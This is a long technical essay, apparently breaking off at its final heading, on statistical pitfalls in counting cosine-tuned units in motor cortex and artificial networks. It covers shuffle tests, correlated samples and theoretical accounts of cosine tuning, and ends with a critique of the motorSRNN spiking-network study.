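A shuffle test is useless with only four direction averages. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four directions, but R² depends only on which averages end up opposite each other, and there are just three ways to pair them. Even a perfect fit therefore ties with at least a third of the shuffles, so p can never be lower than 1/3. Eight averages can be arranged in 2,520 ways that aren't rotations or reflections of each other, so p can be as low as about 0.0004.

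Researchers get a better test by shuffling the individual trials (single movements) and recomputing the averages each time, which gives enough arrangements even with four directions. Comparing the R² of the four averages still helps little, because the shuffled averages behave like noise and about 5% of shuffles will give an R² above 0.9975. Researchers can instead compare the modulation depth, which tests whether the unit varies with direction by more than its trial-to-trial noise would produce. Units with very small modulation then tend to fail the test unless their noise is even smaller.

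Fitting the cosine directly to the trials has a similar effect. With 100 trials in each of four directions, the fit leaves 397 degrees of freedom instead of one, and the R² needed for p < 0.05 falls to 0.015. According to *Cosinor-based rhythmometry*, the number of time points in a cycle usually has only a slight effect on how well the cosine test detects a rhythm. Four directions are therefore enough to detect that a unit is tuned, provided the researchers do not average the trials in each direction first.

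The targets are still too few to establish the shape of the tuning curve. A unit that responds to a single target would pass a trial-level test as easily as one with smooth cosine tuning. The goodness-of-fit test for repeated trials can check only whether the contrast c differs from zero by more than the noise, and with thousands of trials it will reject cosine tuning because of trivial deviations.

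*3D directional tuning in the orofacial sensorimotor cortex* (2025), a study of tongue movements, tested for directional tuning and cosine tuning separately. It first resampled the trials 1,000 times to determine whether a neuron's firing differed between directions, then used regression to see whether the firing fitted a cosine.

### Held-out data, minimum modulation and more directions

The meaning of an R² on held-out data depends on whether the researchers hold out trials or whole directions. If they hold out trials and keep all the directions, a high R² shows that the tuning is repeatable. A unit that is reliably on for two of four directions and off for the others would score close to 1 on new trials. Holding out whole directions tests the shape of the tuning, but with only four directions it adds nothing when c is zero.

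Requiring a minimum modulation depth would exclude the unit that varies by 0.04%. For firing rates, the natural measure is the modulation depth divided by the baseline, which Georgopoulos and colleagues used as an index of modulation in 1982. It averaged 0.84 across their 241 tuned neurons and was 0.7 for the example neuron. For the unit with averages around 5, it would be 0.0002. The index does not work for every network, because some units have activities that average to zero or below. Dividing by the unit's trial-to-trial noise or by its largest activity avoids this problem, but researchers still have to choose a cutoff and should check whether the tuned-unit count depends on it.

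Using more directions helps most. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry* cites a recommendation of at least six time points per cycle for biological rhythms, and six directions would lower the required R² to 0.86. The directions must also be spread around the circle. Westermark gives a deliberately extreme example in which 24 measurements fall within two hours around the peak of a daily rhythm, equivalent to a 30° arc of directions. Even with an amplitude three times the noise, the chance of detecting the rhythm is only 5.2%, barely above the rate for pure noise. Recorded movements are unlikely to be bunched this tightly, but the example shows why the number of measurements is a poor guide to the test's power.

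Adding directions allows responses that are less like a cosine to pass the F-test. A unit that is on for one half of the circle and off for the other has an R² of at least 0.81, so it passes comfortably with eight directions and by a much wider margin with 24. With 24 directions, a cosine fit can be significant even if it leaves almost three quarters of the variation in the averages unexplained.

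### Units without noise

The p-value is valid only if the test's assumptions hold. *Cosinor-based rhythmometry* lists five: the model fits the data well, the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted curve) are normally distributed, their variance is constant, they are independent, and the parameters do not change over time.

A network without internal noise violates the assumptions that residuals are random and independent. Its units respond identically to identical input, so any residual comes entirely from the curve having the wrong shape.

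Almost any unit connected to the input will vary at least slightly with direction, so the hypothesis that direction makes no difference is false from the start, and rejecting it is not informative. The p-value can still serve as another way of writing R², but it is no longer the probability of a false positive. For noise-free units, a better reference than the 5% false-positive rate is how many units in untrained networks reach the same R².

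When a network decodes recordings from a monkey, its inputs vary from trial to trial even if the network adds no noise. Averages over those inputs therefore have random errors, and trial-level tests are possible.

Silent units, whose activity is the same in every direction, can also appear tuned. They have no variation to explain, so R² is zero divided by zero, which some software may report as a perfect score. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* excluded scores of exactly 1 for this reason, along with scores below −0.1, which indicated a failed fit. One comparison of tuning scores excluded 12 of 3,890 scores from a network trained to recognise handwritten characters and 285 of 3,890 from one trained to track the hand. Counting constant units as perfectly tuned could therefore distort a comparison between networks.

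### Correlated time points

Fitting a cosine to every time step instead of one average per movement gives more data points, but they aren't independent, because neighbouring time steps are usually very similar in both the unit's activity and the direction of the hand. For 10,000 time steps, the formula gives an R² threshold of only 0.0006, which is valid only if all 10,000 measurements are independent.

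Suppose that the correlation between successive steps is 0.95 for the unit's activity and also for the cosine and sine of the direction, and that it fades steadily over longer intervals. By a standard approximation, the 10,000 steps are then equivalent to about 510 independent ones. A unit with no relation to direction would exceed an R² of 0.0006 about 86% of the time, so most of a layer of such units would count as tuned.

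This type of error appears to have affected many studies of single neurons. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examined the claim that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action values. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular choice, and it changes slowly as the animal learns. Earlier studies had regressed neurons' spike counts on estimated action values and reported a significant relationship in 10% to 40% of neurons.

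Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose activity was unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, changing by a small random amount from one trial to the next. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced a little under 10%, since each neuron had two tests at the 5% level. The same analysis also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did represent an action value, so in this case it could not distinguish between the two populations.

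Two slowly changing quantities often drift together for a while by coincidence, and the test produces false positives because it counts every trial during that drift as independent evidence. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein removed the drift, the false positives fell to the expected rate.

Real recordings gave similar results. The analysis compared the activity of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from unrelated simulated experiments. It classified 36% of the motor neurons and 23% of the auditory neurons as representing those values. The motor cortex figure is more relevant to cosine tuning because it shows that activity there drifts enough to produce many false positives.

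Doubling the number of blocks of trials did not reduce the share of false positives. For random walks, theory predicts that this share will rise with the number of trials, because the threshold for significance falls. Two published corrections also failed, because neither removed all of the slow drift. One shuffled the spike counts within each block, and the other added earlier spike counts to the regression.

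The test that did work compared each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. A neuron passed only if its activity was more strongly related to the values from its own session than to nearly all of the others. False positives among the random-walk neurons then fell to the expected 10% or so, but the test was also less sensitive, finding only 29% of the true action-value neurons. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein reanalysed earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of action-value neurons dropped from 32% to 3.6%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), a later study, supports the existence of such neurons but acknowledges that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values make the relationship hard to demonstrate.

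The problem arises only when the unit's activity and the movement direction both change slowly. In a centre-out task with targets in random order, the direction of one movement does not predict the next, so using one average per movement is safe even if the unit's activity drifts. The risk arises when researchers treat time steps within a movement as separate measurements. They can apply the same remedy by pairing the activity from one movement with the directions from another and refitting. This preserves the slow changes within each movement and breaks only the link between activity and direction. The movements should be of similar length, and those with the same target need to be mixed with the rest.

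If neighbouring time points are similar, resampling them one by one makes the estimates look more certain than they are. *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm* (2020) drew time points at random so that all movement directions were equally common, which is a sensible guard against an uneven spread of movements but does not solve this problem.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also describe a problem that would remain even if the measurements were independent. They simulated neurons that represented the probability of choosing an action, which is correlated with both action values. The standard analysis classified 38% of these neurons as representing exactly one action value, because noise often hid the second correlation. In the centre-out task, direction is similarly correlated with other quantities, including the hand's final position and the muscle forces.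 A unit that represents one of these quantities can pass a test for direction, and a non-significant result for that quantity does not rule out that the unit represents it.

### P-values and effect sizes

A p-value measures how unlikely such a good fit would be if the unit were untuned, while R², an effect size, measures how much of the variance in the unit's activity the tuning explains. With few data points, requiring a significant p-value is the stricter test. With thousands, almost any relation is significant, and only the effect size separates strong tuning from weak. A threshold such as R² > 0.2 on held-out time steps can then be far more demanding than p < 0.05.

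Neuroscientists have used both significance tests and R² thresholds. *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control* (2020) uses only the F-test, at p < 0.05 with eight targets. In 1982, Georgopoulos and colleagues applied their R² threshold only to neurons that had passed an F-test for any difference in activity between directions. Amirikian and Georgopoulos did much the same with 20 directions. Of the 61 neurons that passed their first test, 49 also had an R² above 0.75, but that R² was for whichever curve fit each neuron best, so 49 is not a count of cosine-tuned neurons.

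An R² threshold does not by itself give a false-positive rate, and it excludes neurons that are clearly tuned but whose tuning curves are not cosine-shaped. In the 1982 study, 60 of the 241 tuned neurons fell below the R² threshold of 0.7 even though their activity had a single orderly peak, because they responded to only a few directions. A low count of cosine-tuned units in a network can likewise mean that its units are narrowly tuned rather than untuned.

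A third option is to require a precise preferred direction. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* (2026) describes resampling the data to get a confidence interval for each neuron's preferred direction and dropping neurons whose interval was wider than 120°. This suits questions about whether preferred directions change, since a poorly estimated direction would appear to move by chance. A noise-free unit's interval has zero width, so every such unit would qualify.

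Under any criterion, counts of tuned units are comparable only if the directions and the averaging are the same. In a layer whose units follow a cosine over half of the circle and are silent over the other half, about 6% would pass the F-test on averages with four directions, and 100% would pass with eight.

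## Why random and optimal networks can both be cosine-tuned

A network can have many cosine-tuned units before it has learned anything. If its inputs already vary with movement direction in the right way, random weights pass the tuning on. A network could also learn cosine tuning, because under some assumptions it is the most accurate way to control a set of muscles. Counting tuned units therefore cannot show whether the tuning came from the inputs, from learning, or from both.

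### Random weights on directional inputs

Suppose a network receives the direction of a target as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. A unit in its first layer multiplies them by random weights w₁ and w₂ and adds a constant c. By the same identity that turns the cosine fit into a linear regression, the result is a cosine:

w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + c = m cos(θ − θ₀) + c

The weights serve as the fitted coefficients b₁ and b₂, so they determine the modulation depth m and the preferred direction θ₀. R² is exactly 1 unless both weights are zero. If the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, every preferred direction is equally likely, so the untrained layer's preferred directions are also evenly spread.

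If the unit replaces negative sums with zero and c is zero, it follows the cosine over half of the circle and is silent over the other half. With m = 1 and many evenly spaced directions, its mean activity is 1/π and its mean squared activity is 1/4, so its variance is 1/4 − 1/π². The best-fitting cosine has a modulation depth of 1/2 and therefore a variance of 1/8, which gives:

R² = (1/8) / (1/4 − 1/π²) ≈ 0.84

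R² depends heavily on the constant. If the constant equals half the modulation depth, the unit is active over more of the circle and R² rises to 0.96. If it equals minus half the modulation depth, R² falls to 0.61, and the unit would fail the F-test on averages with eight directions but pass easily with 24.

Replacing negative sums with zero also narrows the curve. When c is zero, the half-width is 60°, close to the median of 56° that Amirikian and Georgopoulos measured in M1. Tuning somewhat narrower than a cosine is therefore not evidence of learning either.

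In deeper layers, random mixing gradually degrades the tuning. About 84% of a half-silent unit's variance comes from a component that repeats once around the circle, and about 15% comes from one that repeats twice. A second-layer unit that sums many such units with random weights keeps these proportions on average, but individual units vary. In a wide layer, about 69% of the second-layer sums would have an R² above 0.7, compared with all of the first-layer units. The number of tuned units in an untrained network should therefore fall with depth, which researchers can check by fitting curves before training.

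### Inputs that are already tuned

Networks that decode M1 recordings receive the activity of neurons that are mostly tuned already. A weighted sum of cosines of direction is another cosine, so summing preserves the tuning, but the weights determine whether it becomes cleaner.

Suppose there are 100 input neurons with equal modulation depths and evenly spread preferred directions. A cosine accounts for half of each neuron's variance, and the other half is uncorrelated across neurons. With random weights, both halves accumulate at the same rate, so on average the cosine still accounts for half of the variance in the sum. If each weight is instead proportional to the cosine of the angle between the neuron's preferred direction and some chosen direction, the cosine parts add up while the rest partly cancels, and the cosine's share of the variance (R²) rises to 0.98. Each component of a population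 vector uses weights of this kind. A decoder that learned such weights could gain tuned units during training even though all the tuning came from its inputs.

Baseline firing in the input neurons can also keep the number of tuned units low before training. Suppose every input neuron had a modulation depth 0.84 times its baseline, the average ratio in the 1982 recordings, and the units had no bias term. About a quarter of the units that replace negative sums with zero would then be silent in every direction. Training could increase the number of tuned units merely by making these units active.

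Other networks receive the target's coordinates. Michaels and colleagues used two coordinates, which in a centre-out task are proportional to cos θ and sin θ, so the derivation above applies directly to the first sums the units compute. A network could instead have a separate input for each target, with one switched on at a time. Random weights then assign unrelated values to the targets, and with eight targets only 5% of these sums would pass the F-test. The number of cosine-tuned units before training therefore depends heavily on how researchers code the input.

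### Mussa-Ivaldi's argument from muscle lengths

*Do neurons in the motor cortex encode movement direction?* (Mussa-Ivaldi, 1988) offered an alternative hypothesis. According to *Kinematic Coordinates in Which Motor Cortical Cells Encode Movement Direction* (Ajemian, Bullock and Grossberg, 1998), its central result was that the tuning found in M1 can arise even if a neuron controls how quickly several muscles change length.

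The reason is geometric. From a fixed posture, a small hand movement changes each joint angle in proportion to the movement, and each muscle's length changes in proportion to the joint angles. For a hand moving at speed v in direction θ, a muscle's length therefore changes at a rate of:

v (g₁ cos θ + g₂ sin θ)

The constants g₁ and g₂ depend on the posture and on where the muscle attaches. The rate is a cosine function of hand direction, and so is any weighted sum of such rates. A neuron or unit can therefore be perfectly tuned to hand direction even though its activity depends only on muscles.

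A simulation of larger movements gave nearly the same result. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* (Teka, Hamade and colleagues, 2017) modelled a two-joint arm with six muscles making 20-centimetre reaches in eight directions. Averaged over the reach, the feedback signals that depend on muscle length and velocity fitted a cosine with an R² above 0.9 for all six muscles. A network that receives signals like these does not need training to become cosine-tuned.

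Muscle signals can also distribute the preferred directions unevenly. Suppose the signals are on average twice as strong for movements along one axis as for movements across it. With random weights, about 70% of the units would then prefer a direction within 45° of the stronger axis, compared with 50% if the distribution were even. An uneven distribution is therefore evidence of learning only if it is absent, or different, in the untrained network.

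Ajemian and colleagues proposed comparing postures, because measurements at a single posture cannot distinguish a unit that follows hand direction from one that follows joint rotations or muscle lengths. If a neuron prefers a fixed combination of joint rotations, such as the elbow turning three times as fast as the shoulder, its preferred hand direction should change predictably when the arm changes posture. They compared this hypothesis with two others, in which the preferred direction stays fixed in space or turns with the line from shoulder to hand. Joint angles best explained the neural responses in an earlier experiment on curved movements.

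### Sanger's argument from the analysis

*Theoretical Considerations for the Analysis of Population Coding in Motor Cortex* (Sanger, 1994) gives a more general version of the argument, which starts from an arbitrary tuning curve and does not involve muscles. The regression used to find preferred directions measures only the part of the curve that completes one cycle around the circle. A significant F-test shows that this part is not zero, but other parts may be larger.

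Sanger estimated that 95% of randomly generated tuning curves would pass the test, more than the 83.6% of neurons that passed in the 1988 experiment. This figure cannot hold for every experiment, because the pass rate depends on the number of trials. If a unit has a random average in each of eight directions and no noise from trial to trial, the probability that it passes at the 5% level is:

0.05^(5/(N − 3))

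Here N is the total number of trials. The probability is 5% with one value per direction, 67% with five trials per direction, and 95% with about 37. Noise would lower the probabilities for repeated trials.

With eight directions, only about 5% of random curves would meet the 1982 standard, compared with about 56% of the task-active neurons in that study. The analysis alone therefore does not explain M1's tuning, which is much smoother than a random curve.

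Sanger's other argument does explain the smoothness. If a neuron's firing rate f varies smoothly with the target's position, then over a small enough region it is approximately linear, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For targets at a distance d from the starting point x₀:

f ≈ f(x₀) + d (f₁ cos θ + f₂ sin θ)

The slopes f₁ and f₂ measure how quickly the firing rate changes along the two axes at x₀. The preferred direction is the direction in which firing increases fastest, and it can change with the starting point, as it does in M1. The approximation gets worse as movements get larger, which fits Aflalo and Graziano's finding that neurons are tuned locally but not globally. The argument also applies to most units in artificial networks, because they are smooth or piecewise linear functions of their inputs.

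*Cosine Tuning Minimizes Motor Errors* (Todorov, 2002) summarises a related model by Zhang and Sejnowski. In that model, a neuron is exactly cosine-tuned to the direction of movement at each moment if its firing is proportional to how fast some smooth function of position is changing.

### Why the population vector works

The population vector follows from similarly weak conditions. Suppose that each unit's activity, after subtracting its baseline, is the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction θᵢ. The population vector then points exactly along the movement whenever:

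Σ cos 2θᵢ = 0 and Σ sin 2θᵢ = 0

This is Mussa-Ivaldi's condition that the distribution of preferred directions has no part that repeats twice around the circle. Sanger's version, which also covers three dimensions, requires the components of the preferred directions along the different axes to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, with both measured about zero.

The condition is much weaker than requiring the preferred directions to be evenly spread. If half of the units prefer 0° and the other half prefer 90°, their activities are cos θ and sin θ, and the population vector points exactly in the direction of movement. The population vector also remains accurate when the tuning curves are not pure cosines, as long as their non-cosine parts are unrelated to the preferred directions. Even when the condition fails, a decoder can recover the movement by regression if the preferred directions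 do not all lie along one line.

A different set of weights can often recover joint angles or muscle lengths from the same population. Sanger concludes that such a population does not encode one of these coordinate systems more than another. Scott gives an example in *Population vectors and motor cortex*. The neurons in Todorov's earlier model encode muscle activation, yet their population vectors tend to point in the direction of movement.

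In Sanger's view, finding an uneven distribution of preferred directions, or one that experience can change, would be more informative than finding that a population vector works. Researchers can look for both kinds of distribution in a network.

### Todorov's proof that cosine tuning minimises error

Todorov's 2002 paper approaches the question from the other end, asking which pattern of activity would produce the most accurate force. He considers a set of force generators, which can be muscles or groups of muscles, and assumes that:

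- each generator pulls in a fixed direction, and the forces add up
- activation cannot be negative
- the standard deviation of each generator's force grows in proportion to its mean
- the goal is to minimise the expected squared error of the net force.

Under the third assumption, splitting a force among several generators can reduce the variance. If one generator produces a force μ, the variance is a²μ², where a is the ratio of standard deviation to mean. If two generators pulling the same way each produce μ/2 and their noise is independent, the total variance is half as large. Generators that pull at an angle help less, because some of their noise is in the wrong direction.

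Todorov tested this with eight people who gripped a force sensor with one hand or both, at target forces from 3 to 33 newtons. The two hands represented two muscles, because people cannot easily choose which muscles of one arm to use. The standard deviation grew linearly with force in both conditions. It grew 1.42 times as steeply with one hand as with both (95% confidence interval ±0.25), close to the predicted ratio of √2, or about 1.41.

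The proof starts from the fact that expected squared error is variance plus squared bias. For a given mean force the bias is fixed, so only the variance is left to minimise. With independent noise it is proportional to Σμᵢ², where μᵢ is the mean activation of generator i. If αᵢ is the angle between the generator's pull and the desired force F, the activations must satisfy:

Σ μᵢ cos αᵢ = F and Σ μᵢ sin αᵢ = 0

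The nervous system may also fix the total activation, for example to stiffen the arm by contracting opposing muscles together. For evenly spread generators, the candidate solution is μᵢ = A + B cos αᵢ, with A and B chosen to meet the constraints. Any other solution differs from it by some amounts Δᵢ, which must add no net force and no total activation. It follows that Σ μᵢΔᵢ = 0, and therefore:

Σ (μᵢ + Δᵢ)² = Σ μᵢ² + Σ Δᵢ²

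The right-hand side is smallest when every Δᵢ is zero, so the cosine is the unique optimum.

If A is smaller than B, the formula gives negative activations for some generators, and these are set to zero. In any alternative, those generators can only stay at zero or become more active. Todorov shows that Σ μᵢΔᵢ is therefore zero or positive, so the truncated cosine is still optimal. If the generators are evenly spread, the same curve describes how one generator's activation varies with the direction of the desired force.

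If the total activation is free and the noise is exactly proportional to force, A is zero, and the optimal curve is a cosine over half of the circle and zero over the other half. An untrained unit that replaces negative sums with zero has the same curve, so a cosine fits both with an R² of 0.84. The shape of a tuning curve therefore cannot show whether a network has been optimised.

### How much the proof depends on noise

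The proof requires a quantity proportional to the sum of squared activations, which need not come from noise. Todorov added a penalty on squared effort and got the same tuning. Researchers often train networks with a similar penalty on activity, which could favour cosine tuning even without noise. In simulations with 15 generators, Todorov also replaced the squared error with other powers, from 0.5 to 4, and the optimal tuning curves barely changed.

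The type of noise matters more. If the variance, rather than the standard deviation, were proportional to the mean, the total variance would depend on Σμᵢ. If total activation were also unconstrained, the best solution would use only generators that pull exactly in the desired direction, so the optimal tuning would be as narrow as possible. According to Todorov, the noise in M1 firing is close to this second type. His theorem applies directly to muscles, and extending it to M1 requires also assuming that tuning tends to spread between closely connected areas.

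Todorov expects there to be less reason for cosine tuning in areas further from the muscles, and gives the example of cerebellar cells whose tuning curves can have two peaks. The arguments from linearity more easily explain the widespread directional tuning that Mahan and Georgopoulos report in the brain, although such tuning need not follow a cosine.

The theory makes a more distinctive prediction when muscles pull mostly along one axis. Each muscle should then be most active for forces rotated from its own direction of pull towards the axis with the fewest muscles. In one of Todorov's examples, the density of muscles varies as 1 + 0.8 cos 2α, where α is the angle from the axis with the most muscles. A muscle that pulls at 45° to that axis should be most active for forces at about 67°. Experiments on arm and wrist muscles have found rotations of this kind. There is no reason to expect them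 in a random network, because its input weights are unrelated to its output weights.

### Torques and limb mechanics

In *Computing reaching dynamics in motor cortex with Cartesian spatial coordinates* (2013), Tanaka and Sejnowski derive cosine tuning from the equations of motion. To move the arm, the muscles must produce a torque, or turning force, at each joint. Tanaka and Sejnowski write these torques in spatial coordinates, as sums of cross products between the positions of the limb segments and their accelerations and velocities.

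The cross product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle between them. For a small mass M at distance L from a joint, lying in direction φ and accelerating at rate a in direction θ, the torque is therefore:

M L a sin(θ − φ) = M L a cos(θ − φ − 90°)

This is a cosine with a preferred direction perpendicular to the line from the joint to the mass. A neuron that computes one such term would be cosine-tuned whether or not its tuning was optimal for anything else. The arm's posture also determines which preferred directions are common, so the model predicts an uneven distribution that varies across the workspace.

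This account is mathematically of the same kind as Mussa-Ivaldi's, because the torques at the start of a reach from rest are linear in the acceleration, but it also specifies which linear combinations the neurons compute. A network trained to produce torques need not use those combinations, since many sets of units can add up to the same output.

Teka and colleagues found that feedback from the limb could strengthen the tuning. They calculated the cortical commands needed for straight reaches rather than training a network. Commands for four of the six muscles fitted a cosine with an R² above 0.7, but R² was only 0.47 for the shoulder extensor and 0.30 for the two-joint extensor. Making the muscle feedback ten times stronger raised R² for the shoulder extensor to 0.9, and removing the feedback lowered it to 0.1. The cortex had to compensate for cosine-tuned feedback, so its commands followed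 a similar curve with the opposite preferred direction.

*Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* reports that arm muscles are also directionally tuned, but their preferred directions are distributed differently from those of M1 neurons, so M1 activity is not simply a copy of muscle activity.

### Where the predictions differ

These accounts are partly compatible. If all the inputs are linear in cos θ and sin θ, linear units are cosine-tuned with any weights, so optimisation can change their preferred directions and modulation depths but not the shape of their tuning curves. Learning has more effect on tuning when the inputs allow other shapes, as when each target has its own input.

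A simple network shows how learning can then produce the tuning. Suppose one layer of linear units receives a separate input for each target and the network must output the coordinates of a movement, cos θ and sin θ. Let unit i contribute to the output in direction φᵢ, with strength kᵢ. If the initial outputs are close to zero, the first step of error-reducing training changes the unit's activity for a target in direction θ by an amount proportional to:

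kᵢ cos(θ − φᵢ)

Training thus adds a cosine to every unit's tuning curve, even when the model has no noise, muscles or penalty on activity. The added cosine's preferred direction is the direction in which the unit pushes the output.

| Explanation | Before training | Change with training | Preferred directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing of linear inputs | Many tuned units | None needed | Follow the inputs, so muscle signals can skew them |
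| Minimising motor error | Depends on the inputs | More tuning if the inputs allow other shapes | Related to each unit's effect on the output |
| Computing joint torques | Depends on the inputs | More tuning if the network learns the torque terms | Skewed by the limb and dependent on posture |

The number of tuned units could rise after training under all three explanations, because even a network with tuned inputs can learn to combine them more cleanly. Comparing each unit's preferred direction with its output weights is more informative. The two should be unrelated in an untrained network and become related if training has organised the units around their effects. Researchers can test for the influence of the limb by repeating the centre-out task from several starting postures and comparing the changes in preferred direction with those in the untrained network.

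## The motorSRNN experiment: counting tuned units before and after training

Liu and colleagues built motorSRNN, a recurrent spiking network, to decode arm movements from M1 recordings, and they counted its cosine-tuned units before and after training. The count rose in the layer that receives the recordings. They predicted that learning would also raise the number of cosine-tuned neurons in M1 itself, and reported that it did in two monkeys. Their preprint dates from 2023, and *Proliferation of Cosine-Tuning in Both Artificial Spiking and Cortical Neural Networks* (Liu, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

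### The recordings

Two macaques, B04 and C05, used a joystick with their left hands to move a cursor to a target at the top, bottom, left or right of a screen. They had to hold the cursor on the target for 300 milliseconds within a two-second trial. An array of 96 electrodes in each monkey's right M1 recorded spikes, which the researchers sorted into 157 neurons for B04 and 153 for C05.

They cut the recordings into 50-millisecond windows and paired each window with the joystick's velocity slightly later. They kept the windows in which the joystick moved fast enough as samples and labelled each with the 90° sector containing its direction of movement. This gave 1,981 samples for B04 and 3,755 for C05.

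A random tenth of the samples was used for validation and the rest for training. Windows from the same reach could therefore be in both sets, so the decoding accuracy may be higher than it would be on new reaches.

### The network

The layers of motorSRNN take their names from parts of the primate motor system:

| Layer | Units | Stands for | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 157 or 153 | The recorded M1 neurons | None |
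| MC1 | 64 | First module of the motor cortex | Recordings, itself, feedback from SC |
| MC2 | 32 | Second module of the motor cortex | MC1, itself, feedback from SC |
| SC | 16 | Subcortical region | MC1, MC2, itself |
| Sp | 8 | Spine | SC |
| Ms | 4 | Motor neurons to muscles | Sp, and the recordings directly |

The direct route from the recordings to the output imitates the direct connections from the primate motor cortex to the motor neurons. It also lets the network get some information about direction from the recordings without using MC1.

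Units in the four middle layers accumulate input and emit a pulse when the total reaches a threshold. If u is the accumulated total, I the incoming signal, h the threshold, and s equals 1 when the unit emits a pulse and 0 otherwise, then:

u(t) = α u(t − 1) + (1 − α) R I(t) − h(t) s(t − 1)

The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total carries over to the next time step, and R is a constant. The last term lowers the total after a pulse. The threshold also changes:

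h(t) = h₀ + β η(t)

η(t) = ρ η(t − 1) + (1 − ρ) s(t − 1)

Each pulse raises η, which raises the threshold for the next pulse. The effect then fades at a rate set by ρ. A unit like this compresses strong inputs and cannot fire at a negative rate, so even a perfect cosine input can produce a tuning curve that is flattened at the top and bottom. This flattening makes the unit less likely to pass a test that requires a nearly perfect cosine fit.

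The four output units accumulate input without emitting pulses. At each time step, the network converts their totals into probabilities for the four labels. It then sums each label's probabilities over all time steps and outputs the label with the largest sum.

Training usually relies on the slope of each unit's response, but a pulse is all or nothing, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues used a common workaround, a surrogate gradient, which substitutes a smooth slope during training. The algorithm adjusted the forward and recurrent weights and the units' time constants for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data), but left the feedback weights at their initial values.

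The resulting decoder was over 25% more accurate than an earlier spiking network, and the researchers estimated that it used about a fiftieth of the energy of an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Liu, Chua and colleagues later presented it in *motorSRNN* (2025) as an effective and efficient decoder.

### The rise in the first layer

To count tuned units, the researchers averaged each unit's firing rate across samples, separately for each label, and fitted a cosine to the four averages. A unit counted as tuned if the fit passed the F-test at p < 0.05. With four directions, this requires an R² above 0.9975.

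The network was trained ten times for each monkey. In both datasets, MC1 had significantly more tuned units on average after training than before (two-sample t-test across runs). The histograms of preferred directions give a loose upper bound on these averages, because they pool all ten runs and their scale ends at 12 units per bin. If the bins were 18° wide, for example, the ten runs together could have at most 240 tuned units, an average of 24 out of 64 per run.

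The baseline for these counts is the 3.2 units per run that noise would produce. If the 64 units were independent, an average over ten runs would have to exceed about 4.3 to be distinguishable from noise. In practice the units share their inputs, so the threshold should be higher. The ten runs also use the same recordings, so an accidental feature of one day's data could raise the count in all of them. Agreement between the two monkeys is therefore more reassuring than agreement between runs.

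A t-test comparing the counts before and after training makes noise alone an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it does not establish that either count is above chance.

Liu and colleagues also plotted each unit's R² before training against its R² afterwards, and marked the newly tuned units in red. With 640 units per monkey, about 30 dots would be red even if every unit's averages were noise both times, because 95% of the units would fail the tuning test before training and 5% of those would pass it afterwards. About as many would lose their tuning by chance. The red dots show which units gained tuning, but only the difference between the number of gains and the number of losses is evidence that training increased the count.

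Both of the study's example units were newly tuned. In the study, 0° is left, 90° is up and 180° is right, so the unit that prefers about 231° is tuned to movements down and to the right, and the one that prefers about 101° is tuned to movements almost straight up.

### More tuned units or stronger modulation

The count can rise without any unit's tuning curve changing shape. Suppose that all 64 units follow a true cosine both before and after training, and that training only doubles the modulation depth, from 0.2 to 0.4 times the standard deviation between samples. B04's data contain about 495 samples per direction. If the researchers averaged over all of them, each unit would have a 25% chance of passing the test before training and a 47% chance afterwards, so the expected count would rise from 16 to 30.

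Training a classifier can easily strengthen modulation in this way, because larger differences in activity between labels make the classes easier to separate. Training can also reduce noise. Liu and colleagues found that firing rates in motorSRNN fell during training, which they consider consistent with efficient coding. This is the idea that the nervous system conveys information with as few spikes as possible. Lower rates often vary less from sample to sample, so the drop could also have made the averages more precise.

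The researchers could distinguish between these possibilities with their existing data. To show which units already vary with direction before training, they could report each unit's modulation depth and sample-to-sample noise alongside its p-value, or fit the cosine to individual samples.

Liu and colleagues defend using four directions by citing an earlier analysis of human motor cortex recordings that also fitted cosines to four directions and applied an F-test. But the test depends on modulation depth and noise, which affects the comparison before and after training even if every tuning curve is a cosine.

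Averages over 50 milliseconds also leave out the timing of the pulses. Liu and colleagues suggest that timing carries information about direction, because motorSRNN was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that received only firing rates. But the support vector machine was also linear, unlike motorSRNN, which could explain some or all of the difference in accuracy. If timing does carry information about direction, a count based on average rates misses part of what the network uses to distinguish directions.

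### Persistence and depth

The number of cosine-tuned units in MC1 stayed roughly stable during training, which Liu and colleagues call persistency. They take this as a sign that motorSRNN could be used to study how the brain preserves cosine tuning.

Part of the stability comes from the learning rate, which determines the size of each weight change and fell every 20 epochs. In the last 20 of the 100 epochs it was 24% of its original value for B04 and 6% for C05, so the weights could not change as much late in training. The network also updates its weights after every 32 samples, or about 56 times per epoch for B04 and 106 for C05. A count taken after the first epoch can therefore already reflect a good deal of learning.

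The count can also stay the same while the tuned units change, for example if five units become tuned in an epoch and five others stop being tuned. Such turnover is likely when many units are close to the threshold. Ruling it out would require following the same units from epoch to epoch and checking that their preferred directions don't change.

Liu and colleagues found fewer tuned units in the deeper layers and suggest that these layers represent more complex features than the direction of the hand. However, the layers also shrink, from 64 units to 32, 16 and 8, so the counts would fall from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 even if one unit in eight were tuned in every layer. Comparing the share of tuned units in each layer would avoid this problem, but the share would be very imprecise in the spine layer, where one unit is 12.5% of the total. The published layer histograms also come from a single run per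 monkey.

Even a declining share would not show that training had made the deeper layers more abstract, because random weights can also produce a decline.

### Tuned inputs

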